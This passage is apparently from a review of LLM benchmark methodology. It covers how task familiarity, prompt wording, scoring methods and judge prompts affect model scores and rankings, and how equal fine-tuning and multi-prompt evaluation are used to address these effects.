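Some of what the models had practised turned out to be a question format. ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions) and HellaSwag both have four answers per question, but testers usually don't show the model the list. Instead, they compare the log-likelihoods the model assigns to each answer. MMLU questions normally list the options and ask for a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried both formats with the same questions.

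| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, options not listed | Gap, options listed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points |

None of the gaps in the first column is statistically significant. The newer models apparently did not know more of the answers than older models trained with the same amount of computation, but they were better at choosing from a list. Memorising test items is unlikely to explain this, since it should have helped in both formats. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the MMLU practice questions, the gaps with listed options fell to 1.4 points on ARC Challenge and 0.9 on HellaSwag. The practice material therefore needs to resemble the task, but it can come from a different test.

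A tester who counts how often science questions appear in a corpus could miss this effect, because the difference lies in how often the form of the question appeared in the model's training text.

Practice also lowered the amount of computation a model needed to score above chance. Among the older models, the threshold on MMLU was about 1.3 × 10²² computing operations without extra practice and about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times lower, after 64,000 practice questions. In a simpler regression without a threshold, the share of the variation in accuracy that computation explained rose from 63% to 95%. Computation alone would therefore have predicted MMLU accuracy much better for models with equal practice.

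### Agreement between benchmarks

If unequal practice distorts benchmark scores, removing the inequality should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, first released in July 2025. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The original models came from six families and had at most 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

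For each pair of benchmarks, they measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of models}}$$

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means 88%, so equal practice halved the disagreements. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without listed answers, changed most. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

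Measurement noise does not explain the improvement, because agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.80 even on benchmarks with more than 2,000 test items. But Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which fine-tuning failed to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the result applies to tests where this kind of practice helps.

Much of the agreement comes from model size. A model with 14 billion parameters will beat one with 70 million on nearly any test once both have practised, and no one needs a benchmark to predict that. When the researchers compared only models of similar size, agreement was lower:

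| Parameters | Average tau, models as released | Average tau, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1–2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2–3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6–7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7–8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9–10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal practice increased agreement between benchmarks in every size group, so the improvement does not come only from bringing out differences in size. But it was small in some groups, and some groups had as few as five models. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks ranked 64% of model pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The order of two such models on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to their order on another, with or without fine-tuning.

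Zhang and colleagues also ranked models by how well they predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. For models without instruction tuning, this ranking, made before any fine-tuning, had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. The higher figure is good evidence that fine-tuning did not create the agreement among the benchmark rankings. It also suggests that, for models without instruction tuning, benchmark scores after equal practice may add little information, because general skill at predicting text already gives nearly the same order.

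In the main comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the models for both benchmarks in each pair, so the rise to 0.76 shows only that the ranking after practice on one task predicted the ranking after practice on another. That is the prediction someone needs if they plan to fine-tune a model for their own work. The comparison does not show whether the ranking after practice also predicts results without practice, which matters to anyone who will use the model as released.

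### Practice without a training set

The choice of practice material for fine-tuning can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset.

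One proposed method needs only one solved example. The model first practises that example by reinforcement learning until it has learned the form of the task. It then practises on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. It writes 32 answers to each question, and a program rewards those that match the most common one. With this method, accuracy on the same 500 problems varied by less than one point when the researchers changed the solved example. The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

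To check whether practising on test questions without the answers inflates scores, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half the questions and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. But the second stage can fail badly on its own. When they skipped the solved example on a test of medical diagnosis, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. The method also does not suit tasks such as writing code, where correct answers can look very different from one another.

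Wang and Heckel used it to compare a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve their reasoning. In published results, those versions scored 27 points higher on average. After equal practice, most of the advantage disappeared, though a version trained on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead. The two sets of scores are not fully comparable, because the first came from the original papers and the second from tests that limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which may hold back models that reason at length.

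### Should users care about a score after practice?

People mostly use a model as its developer released it. If one model has practised multiple-choice questions and another hasn't, the first really is better at them, and a user who needs multiple-choice questions answered should choose it. Zhang and colleagues accept this. In the 2025 preprint, they recommended equal practice as a default part of benchmarking, but in the published version they describe it as a complement to ordinary testing, which remains the better guide to how a model will do without further training.

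They also argue that no benchmark matches a user's work exactly, and that many organisations adapt a model before using it. How much this matters depends on the work. The score after practice is closer to the criterion for a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records, but the ordinary score is closer for a chatbot that answers whatever people ask.

Comparing a model's scores before and after practice can show why it fails. On the medical diagnosis test, practice with Wang and Heckel's method raised the accuracy of MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model, from 69% to 86%. A hospital that saw only the 69% score might have concluded that the model lacked medical knowledge, when the problem was partly unfamiliarity with the task.

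The same idea could help with paired tasks, where it is often unclear whether the rare version is also harder. A tester could fine-tune a model on many examples of both versions and test it again. If the gap in scores closed, lack of practice would be the likely cause, and if it stayed, the rare version would probably be harder in itself. A forecast of the released model's performance would still need the original gap, because that model has had less practice at the rare version.

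An easier option is to put a few solved examples in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models five examples instead of fine-tuning them, average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. This method needs no access to the model's parameters, and users can do the same in their own prompts.

Fine-tuning takes far longer. Wang and Heckel needed 19 minutes to run GSM8K in the ordinary way on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a large set of mathematics problems added 10 hours, so the whole test took about 32 times as long. With their own method, it took 6.6 times as long. Zhang and colleagues suggest that testers could save some of this time by running fewer benchmarks, since the results agree more after fine-tuning. That saving is doubtful for comparisons between models of similar size, because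 the benchmarks still often disagree on them.

Access is a harder problem. Many benchmarks have no training set, and some companies do not let outsiders fine-tune their models easily. Even where they do, a developer may have trained its model on private practice material that no tester can match. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 preprint that this would be difficult to correct for. The models in these studies all had downloadable parameters, and none had more than 70 billion, so the evidence for equal practice does not yet cover the leading commercial models.

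## Testing each item under several prompt wordings

Listing the answer options helped newer models more than older ones, although the questions stayed the same. Much smaller changes to a prompt can also affect a score. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply the same random three-digit numbers written in four formats.

| Number format | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 293 | 46% |
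| Lowercase words | two hundred ninety-three | 39% |
| Capitals | TWO HUNDRED NINETY-THREE | 35% |
| Alternating capitals | tWo HuNdReD nInEtY-tHrEe | 17% |

GPT-4 did significantly worse with alternating capitals than with any other format, while the differences among the other three were not statistically significant. A tester who used only digits would have overestimated its accuracy with alternating capitals by 29 percentage points.

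Most benchmarks use a single wording for each task. This can lead to what statisticians call the fixed-effect fallacy, in which a researcher measures something under one fixed condition, calculates the margin of error from the number of items alone, and then draws conclusions about conditions they never tried. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median of a list changed by more than sampling error when each number had a name attached. When GPT-4 multiplied two numbers of different lengths, its accuracy sometimes depended on which number came first.

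In a multi-prompt evaluation, the tester scores a model on the same items under several wordings and reports the distribution of scores.

### Writing the wordings and checking their meaning

Sclar and colleagues introduced an early method, FormatSpread, in 2023. It changes small details of a prompt's format, such as punctuation, and measures the difference between the best and worst scores. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this difference reached 76 points on some tasks.

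In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 reword task instructions, either by rephrasing the original or by first describing the task and then writing new instructions from the description. They read all of the roughly 5,000 results and removed the faulty ones. For LMentry, a set of simple language tasks, 90% were correct, which left about 240 wordings per task. For BIG-bench Hard, a set of more difficult tasks, 84% were correct, which left about 175 per task.

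Whether two texts mean the same can depend on context. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that "My dog is sick" can stand in for "My chihuahua is sick" when the listener knows the dog, but someone who dislikes chihuahuas may still love dogs. In a test, two wordings are equivalent for practical purposes if the same answer key holds for every item. "Name a word without the letter e" and "Name a short word without the letter e" look similar, but a long word without an e is a correct answer only to the first.

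Mizrahi and colleagues found that leaving the faulty wordings in hardly changed how the models ranked by their average or best score. A tester who only wants a ranking may therefore be able to skip the manual check. The check is still useful for forecasting accuracy, since wordings that change the task can shift every model's score.

### Varying wording and format separately

A tester can vary the instruction, the wording of the question, the number format, the labels of the answer options or the separators between solved examples. If two prompts differ in several of these ways, the tester can't tell which difference affected the score. To separate the effects, the tester can give the model the same items under every combination. Four instructions and three number formats, for example, make twelve prompts. The tester can then average scores over the formats to compare the instructions, and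 over the instructions to compare the formats.

Changing the format can also add steps to a task. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) includes numbers such as 4_958,155, where the underscore separates thousands and the comma is the decimal point, and requires answers in the same format. A model could do the arithmetic correctly and still be marked wrong for its formatting, so the study separates arithmetic errors from other failures. In some cases, the model kept writing until it ran out of tokens without giving an answer in the required format.

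One condition in the median test changed the numbers themselves, using whole numbers below 100 instead of decimals up to 20,000. That probably made the task easier, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of format.

### Assigning wordings to items

The most thorough design tests every item with every wording, but with 1,000 items and 10 wordings, this requires 10,000 responses. A smaller design divides the items at random among the wordings, 100 to each. This requires only 1,000 responses, as many as a test with a single wording, and the overall average still covers all ten wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues did something similar to save money on OpenAI's models. They drew a random wording for each item and repeated the procedure 20 times.

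Dividing the items among the wordings gives a good estimate of mean accuracy but a poor estimate of how much accuracy varies between wordings. Suppose 100 wordings are equally good, the model's true accuracy is 50%, and each wording gets 100 different items. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the best and worst of the 100 scores will differ by about 25 points through chance alone. To measure the spread, the tester needs to use the same items under every wording or a statistical model that corrects for differences between items. Very short tests are a problem in either case. Some LMentry tasks have only 26 items, so each answer is worth nearly four points.

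### Choosing what to report

The right figure depends on who will write the prompts when the model is used. The table below combines the advice of Mizrahi and colleagues with that of Polo and colleagues.

| Who writes the prompts | What to report |
|---|---|
| Many people, each in their own words | The mean and the spread around it |
| People with little experience of prompting | A low percentile, such as the 5th |
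| A developer who will tune one prompt and keep it | The best score, checked on new items |

The developer needs new items because the best of 200 wordings probably came out ahead partly by luck. A model's best and average scores can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, the model Falcon scored 74% with its best wording but only 17% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best score and the mean. For Falcon that is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. The combined score is meant for choosing a model for many different applications, but it does not predict accuracy in any of them.

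Testers comparing models should report changes in the models' ranking separately from changes in their average score, since either can occur without the other. *AlienBench* (2026), in which models describe a creature from another planet, uses a baseline prompt and five rewordings. For each pair of wordings, it reports the average change in a model's score and the rank correlation between the models' scores under the two wordings.

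### Estimating the whole distribution from few responses

Polo and colleagues developed a method called PromptEval that estimates the score for every wording without collecting every response. It has four steps:

1. Pick one of the wordings with the fewest responses so far, pair it with one of the items with the fewest responses, and record whether the model answers correctly. Repeat until the budget runs out.
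2. Fit a statistical model to the recorded answers.
3. For each wording, fill in the missing answers with the probabilities that the statistical model predicts, and average them with the recorded ones.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the median or any other percentile.

The statistical model comes from educational testing. It gives each wording *i* a value θᵢ for how much it helps, and each item *j* a difficulty βⱼ:

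$$P(\text{correct}_{ij})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

With a wording of value 1, the model has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. Because the estimate of a wording's value accounts for item difficulty, a wording that happened to be tested on easy items does not look better than it is. In more elaborate versions, a wording's value depends on features of its text, so results for one wording also improve the estimates for similar wordings.

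On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated percentiles of accuracy across 100 wordings using only as many model responses as two ordinary evaluations. For a single task, 200 responses were usually enough to estimate the median, which is about 1% of all the possible responses on BIG-bench Hard. Estimating accuracy for the best and worst wordings took more responses. The basic version of PromptEval assumes that a wording changes the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount for every item, so it would miss a wording that lowers accuracy only on rare tasks.

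Polo and colleagues also used the full MMLU data to compare 15 open models. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the scores varied little with the wording, and Llama 3 70B always came first. But within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst wording was typically around 10 points. Different models did best with different wordings, so finding one good prompt for all of them can't solve the problem.

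### Why averaging can improve prediction

Suppose a tester scores a group of models under one wording. Part of the variation between models would reappear under any other wording, and the rest comes from the wording that the tester happened to choose. The reliability *r* is the share that would reappear. Averaging over *k* wordings keeps that share and divides the variance of the rest by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

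$$r_k=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)/k}=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. An unreliable test also correlates less with whatever it is supposed to predict:

$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\rho_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{r_k}$$

Here ρ_true is the correlation that a perfectly reliable version of the test would have with the criterion. If *r* is 0.6 and ρ_true is 0.70, the observed correlation with one wording is 0.70 × √0.6 = 0.54. With five wordings, reliability rises to 3 / 3.4 = 0.88 and the observed correlation rises to 0.66.

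| Wordings | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The first few wordings provide most of the benefit, and the correlation cannot exceed 0.70 however many are used. Averaging over wordings will not help if the test has the wrong items for the criterion.

The calculation assumes a perfectly measured criterion. If the criterion had a reliability of 0.8, the 0.66 would fall to 0.59. The calculation also assumes that all the wordings are equally reliable and resemble the ones people will use. It applies to the mean score, not the best or worst. The value of *r* depends on the group of models, and is higher for a group that ranges from very weak to very strong than for five close competitors.

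The assumption that different wordings have unrelated effects is the most likely to fail. If one language model wrote all the paraphrases, they may share a style that suits some tested models better than others. If the effects correlate at 0.3 between wordings, using five wordings raises the observed correlation only to 0.62. The tester might not notice, because the scores under any two wordings would correlate at 0.72, which makes the test look more reliable than it is.

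A reliability of 0.6 is within the range of published results. Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's *W* to measure how well their wordings agreed on the ranking of models. *W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With so many wordings, it is almost the same as the average rank correlation between two of them, which is a rough estimate of *r*. *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. It is better evidence than the pairs of wordings they show that rank the models in mostly opposite orders, because 175 wordings give over 15,000 pairs to choose from.

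Better reliability makes better prediction possible but does not prove it. Whether paraphrased benchmarks predict other results better is a question for direct tests.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Testers often put a few solved examples before a question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these examples. They tried 30 options, including a comma, a hash sign and a line break, and recorded the gap between the best and worst scores.

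| Model | Gap on MMLU | Gap on ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 points | 10.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 points | not reported |

One study could put any of the models it ranked in first place on MMLU by changing one character in the prompt. The gaps were much smaller on ARC Challenge, so a result from one benchmark may not hold for another.

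GPT-4o had the largest gap between separators, but that gap was also the least typical. The model scored 33.0% with a question mark and 78.6% with an at sign, but it averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for over half of that variance. The gap between best and worst would be a poor guide for someone who separates examples with line breaks, as most people probably do. Some of the loss is easy to prevent. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt that named the separator, Qwen's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%.

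In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions and kept the instruction fixed. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks and tested 34 models on them. On MMLU, 28 models did worse with a mix of wordings than with the original questions, and only one did better. But the models' rankings hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark.

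This looks much more stable than the rankings in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, probably for two reasons. The average accuracy of the 34 models ranged from 24% to 87%, and rewording will rarely reverse gaps of that size. Each question also had its own paraphrases, so helpful and unhelpful wordings could cancel out over thousands of questions. A reworded instruction affects every item, so its effect does not cancel out. A designer who can vary the wording of either the questions or the instruction, but not both, should therefore vary the instruction.

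Individual answers were less stable than the rankings. On average, the models gave more than one answer across the six versions for 15% to 30% of the questions. Lunardi and colleagues did not check the paraphrases by hand, so changes in meaning may explain part of this inconsistency and part of the drop in accuracy. They also suspect that some models had memorised the original questions. Mizrahi and colleagues saw a similar advantage for original wordings. OpenAI's models did better with a benchmark's original instructions than with the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases.

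*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, October 2026) recommends using several prompts. The researchers evaluated 26 models with 2 billion parameters on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They compared many evaluation setups and preferred those in which scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently from one stage of training to the next. When two setups differed only in the number of prompts, the single-prompt setup won 37% of comparisons, and 35% when the researchers repeated the analysis with three larger models. Whether they used the mean or the best score across prompts made little difference.

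These criteria measure how clear the signal is during training, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a setup could meet them while measuring only a narrow ability. Using several prompts also does not make up for other choices in the setup. For example, two setups that both used several prompts ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, with a tau of −0.6. They differed in whether they listed the answer options and in how they calculated and combined the scores.

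### How much of the spread comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how testers score answers. With log-likelihood scoring, the probabilities of the bare letters "A" and "B" may be a poor guide to the model's answer if the wording makes it likely to begin with "The answer is". Exact matching can also fail, for instance when the model uses a synonym. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on the BIG-bench tasks, so scoring may account for part of the spread in their results.

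Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers in the usual ways and with a model judge, a language model that is given the question, the correct answer and the response, and labels the response right or wrong. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge.

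The rankings also became more consistent. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the scoring program could recognise equivalent formulas, and the correlation was 0.96 whether the program or a judge scored the answers.

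These correlations can serve as rough estimates of *r* in the formulas above, although they are based on only four models. Assume again that the true correlation with some criterion is 0.70. On ARC Challenge, log-likelihood scoring with one wording would give an observed correlation of about 0.38, and averaging over five wordings would raise it to 0.58. Switching to the judge would give 0.67 with one wording. A tester with a poor scoring method should therefore improve it before adding wordings. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, averaging over five wordings with the judge would still raise the correlation from about 0.50 to 0.64.

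### Rewording the answer options

Log-likelihood scores also depend on the wording of the answer options, which most multi-prompt tests don't vary. A model may know that a mineral leaves a coloured mark on a tile but give a low probability to the benchmark's phrasing of that fact. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested this by training models on the same content in different words. One model learned from ordinary English text, one from a Spanish translation, and one from English that a model had translated into Spanish and back.

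They then scored the models with a method they call ParaEval. A language model writes five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong. The score of option *i* is the log-probability of its likeliest version:

$$s_i=\max_j\ \log P(a_{ij}\mid q)$$

where *q* is the question and *a*ᵢⱼ is version *j* of the option. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The table shows how far the model trained on ordinary English was ahead.

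| Compared with | Benchmark | Lead, original options | Lead, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translated English, 1 billion parameters | ARC-Easy | 2.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Back-translated English, 1 billion parameters | HellaSwag | 4.4 points | −1.3 points |
| Spanish, 1 billion parameters | MMLU | 2.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Spanish, 8 billion parameters | MMLU | 3.4 points | 0.4 points |

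Janeiro and colleagues conclude that the original leads were mostly false, because the models had the same knowledge. This conclusion assumes that the translations lost nothing important. An independent test on ARC-Easy supports it. When the small English and Spanish models wrote out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

ParaEval can lower scores as well as raise them. Rewording only the correct answers raised the small models' accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, while rewording only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12. Rewording both lowered the small English model's accuracy from 72.3% to 70.5%. Some of the wrong answers had apparently been easy to reject because they were awkwardly phrased.

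Taking the most likely version is reasonable for testing whether a model knows a fact in any form. It is less suitable for predicting success with one particular phrasing, and Janeiro and colleagues note that averaging over the versions would instead measure robustness to phrasing. Unadjusted log-probabilities also tend to favour short texts, and the researchers asked for a short version of every option, so ParaEval may partly be a test with shorter options. The gap between English and Spanish scores shrank similarly for open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, but those models had not learned from matched text, so nobody knows how large the gap should be.

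### Model judges are sensitive to wording too

When a language model judges the answers, the wording of the judge's prompt can matter too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took judge prompts from published evaluations and wrote four paraphrases of each. Three people compared pairs of these prompts and mostly agreed that both prompts in a pair asked for the same task. The researchers then ran all five versions of each prompt with five judge models on 12 datasets.

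They measured agreement between the verdicts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When a judge ran the same prompt five times with almost no randomness in its output, kappa was 0.89. With reworded prompts, it averaged 0.24 according to the paper's text, but 0.40 across its main results. People who rated answers with the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. When the judges repeated one prompt with a common amount of randomness, their kappa was 0.39, so on the higher average, rewording the prompt reduced agreement about as much as letting the judge answer partly at random.

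This weakens Hua and colleagues' argument but doesn't overturn it. Their judge only had to decide whether a response matched a reference answer. Many judges in the later study scored qualities such as how interesting a reply was, and those scores were among the least consistent. Scores for correctness on a five-point scale had a kappa of 0.47, and scores for whether an answer followed from the evidence had a kappa of 0.69. Hua and colleagues also got nearly the same results on ARC Challenge with a different judge model, and their judge's verdicts closely matched those of human graders. But they did not reword the judge's prompt, so their small standard deviations don't include variation from the judge's wording.

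Rewording a judge's prompt can also change which model wins. Subasic and colleagues compared four models on SQuAD, which has reference answers, and found that the rankings from two versions of the judge prompt were only weakly correlated, with an average tau of 0.18. But on one set of everyday conversations, the order never changed. Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 different prompts to compare four models of similar ability, and the ranking changed in 36% of them. Rankings are most likely to change when models have similar scores, so a tester should reword the judge's prompt at least in those cases.

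Combining verdicts from several prompt versions can improve agreement with human ratings. Subasic and colleagues got the closest match when they accepted a verdict only if at least three of the five versions agreed on it. On one dataset, the correlation with human ratings was 0.63, compared with 0.54 for a simple average. However, on scales with more than two marks, about 41% of cases had no majority, so the improvement may come partly from leaving out hard cases. Subasic and colleagues also warn that five verdicts from one judge model may not be independent, in which case using five versions helps less than the reliability formula predicts.

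### Which part of the spread belongs to the model

The best evidence comes from answers that people graded. Hua and colleagues took 50 questions from each of their six benchmarks, collected one model's answers under all 12 templates, and had people mark them. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. This share was 88% for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, 68% for MATH, and 52% for GPQA Diamond. On the remaining questions, correctness changed with the template. Log-likelihood scoring and a faulty automatic judge cannot explain those changes because people graded the answers, and random sampling cannot explain them because the models always chose the most probable next word. Apart from occasional grading errors, the changes therefore reflect real differences in the model's answers.

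Hua and colleagues take these results as further evidence that wording has little effect, which is fair for average accuracy but not for single answers. On ARC Challenge, 14% of the questions had mixed results. If a model's answers to 14% of 1,000 questions were coin tosses under each new wording, the standard deviation of its accuracy would be only 0.6 points, close to the half a point they measured for Gemma 2. The changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out. This variation matters to someone who asks one hard question, but a firm that wants to know how many of 10,000 routine questions a model will get right can largely ignore it once the scoring is sound.

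Whether a badly formatted answer should count as the model's failure depends on the use the test is meant to predict. If a firm's software accepts only a single letter, "The answer is B" will fail in use, so a strict scoring rule predicts performance better than a lenient one. The same strict rule underestimates the model when a person reads the answers.

A tester can separate variation caused by the model from variation caused by the scoring by having the model write answers under several wordings, then scoring them with the automatic rule and grading a sample of the same answers by hand. Any variation that disappears under hand grading came from the scoring. Nobody appears to have done this for the separator results of Su and colleagues, so it is unknown how much of those large gaps came from the model. On the benchmarks where Hua and colleagues compared scoring methods, the swings of tens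 of points came mostly from log-likelihood scoring. The remaining variation in average accuracy was much smaller, but many answers to individual questions still changed, especially on difficult questions.

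## Varying task frequency and wording in one test

Paired tests usually compare common and rare tasks using one wording, and multi-prompt tests usually vary the wording of tasks whose frequency nobody has counted. Neither shows how a model does on a rare task with an unhelpful wording, where its accuracy may be lowest. The effects of frequency and wording could well depend on each other. If a model learned a skill from text about one subject, a phrase from that subject may help it use the skill. A common task also appears in training text in more phrasings than a rare one, so an unfamiliar phrasing may lower accuracy more on the rare task.

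Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. To measure an interaction between task frequency and wording, a tester has to cross them, which means testing every frequency level with every wording.

### The Celsius experiment

GPT-4 applied the formula (9/5)*x* + 32 much better than a rare formula, although the prompts never said that it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether saying so would help. They kept the formula and the numbers fixed and used three prompts:

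- The basic prompt told the model to multiply the number by 9/5 and add 32.
- The Celsius prompt began with an extra sentence: "In this task, you must convert a number from Celsius to Fahrenheit."
- The control prompt began with a sentence that added no information: "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input."

To make it less likely that the models had memorised the answers, the researchers used numbers above 500 that were not multiples of 10. In a sample of C4, this ruled out 99.8% of the passages that gave a temperature in both units.

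GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did best with the Celsius prompt, but did much better with the control prompt than with the basic one. The differences between each pair of prompts were statistically significant for both models. For the input 842, where the correct answer is 1547.6, GPT-4 answered 1517.6 with the basic prompt, 1537.6 with the control prompt and 1547.6 with the Celsius prompt.

Part of the improvement came from having any introductory sentence at all, and McCoy and colleagues could not explain why that helped. Without the control, a tester would have credited the whole improvement to the mention of temperature. Only the difference between the Celsius prompt and the control is evidence that a familiar setting helps, and that difference has two possible explanations. The model may be able to apply the formula in general but do so more reliably when the prompt mentions temperature, or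 it may have memorized some of the temperature pairs in the test, even though the inputs were unusual.

The experiment also used only the common formula, so it cannot show whether wording matters more for rare tasks. A crossed version would also test the rare formula, (7/5)*x* + 31, with the same basic and control prompts. The third prompt for the rare formula would have to name an invented temperature scale, because calling the formula a Celsius conversion would be false. If the generic sentence helped equally with both formulas but naming the scale helped only with the common one, the familiar setting would be the likely cause of the difference.

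### Are predictable prompts better?

Few wordings have a setting as obvious as Celsius, so a tester needs a more general measure of how familiar a wording is. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, used perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

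If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Gonen and colleagues first tried to count prompts in the training text of OPT, an open model from Meta, but only 9 of their 108 prompts for one task appeared there word for word.

They started with a few handwritten prompts per task and made about 100 more by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and translating them into other languages and back. They calculated each prompt's perplexity with the test input included and averaged it over 1,000 inputs. The table shows the correlation between perplexity and accuracy across each task's prompts. A negative correlation means more predictable prompts had higher accuracy.

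| Task | OPT, 175 billion parameters | Bloom, 176 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical or not | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

The relationship between a prompt's predictability and accuracy is strong for some tasks and absent or slightly reversed for others. Choosing the most predictable prompts raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom.

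The prompts differed in more than familiarity. On AG News, OPT scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" The second question also makes it clearer that the answer should be a label. Gonen and colleagues also scored the options by log-likelihood, which Hua and colleagues showed can exaggerate the effect of wording.

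The closest recent test measured word frequency instead of perplexity. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini rewrite each GSM8K problem ten times in simpler, more common words and ten times in rarer, more complex ones. For each problem, they kept the versions with the highest and lowest average word frequency. Three annotators compared both versions with the original, and the researchers kept only the 738 of 1,319 problems for which all three agreed that the meaning was the same.

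| Model | Rare wording | Common wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
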